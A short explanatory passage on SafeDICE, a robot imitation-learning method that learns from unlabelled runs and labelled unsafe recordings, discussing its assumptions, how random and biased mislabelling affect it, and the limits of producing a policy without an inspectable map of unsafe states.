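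SafeDICE assumes that the unlabelled runs contain enough good behaviour to be worth copying, instead of assuming that each expert was optimal for a known reward. Its unsafe labels come from real events, so an odd but harmless detour is not mistaken for evidence of an obstacle.

Recordings can still be mislabelled. If good runs are mislabelled as violations at random, the subtraction cancels the error, at least with unlimited data. Suppose 10 per cent of the "violations" in the example were really good runs. N would become 50, 45 and 5 per cent, the smallest ratio would rise to 0.44, and the recovered behaviour would be the same as before. But if a reviewer wrongly flags only one kind of good run, the robot will imitate that kind too rarely, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

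The method also produces a policy rather than a map of the unsafe set, so someone checking its labels cannot look up whether it treats a particular square as forbidden. Sending the robot to the window instead of the charger would require new recordings, whereas a learned constraint could be reused.
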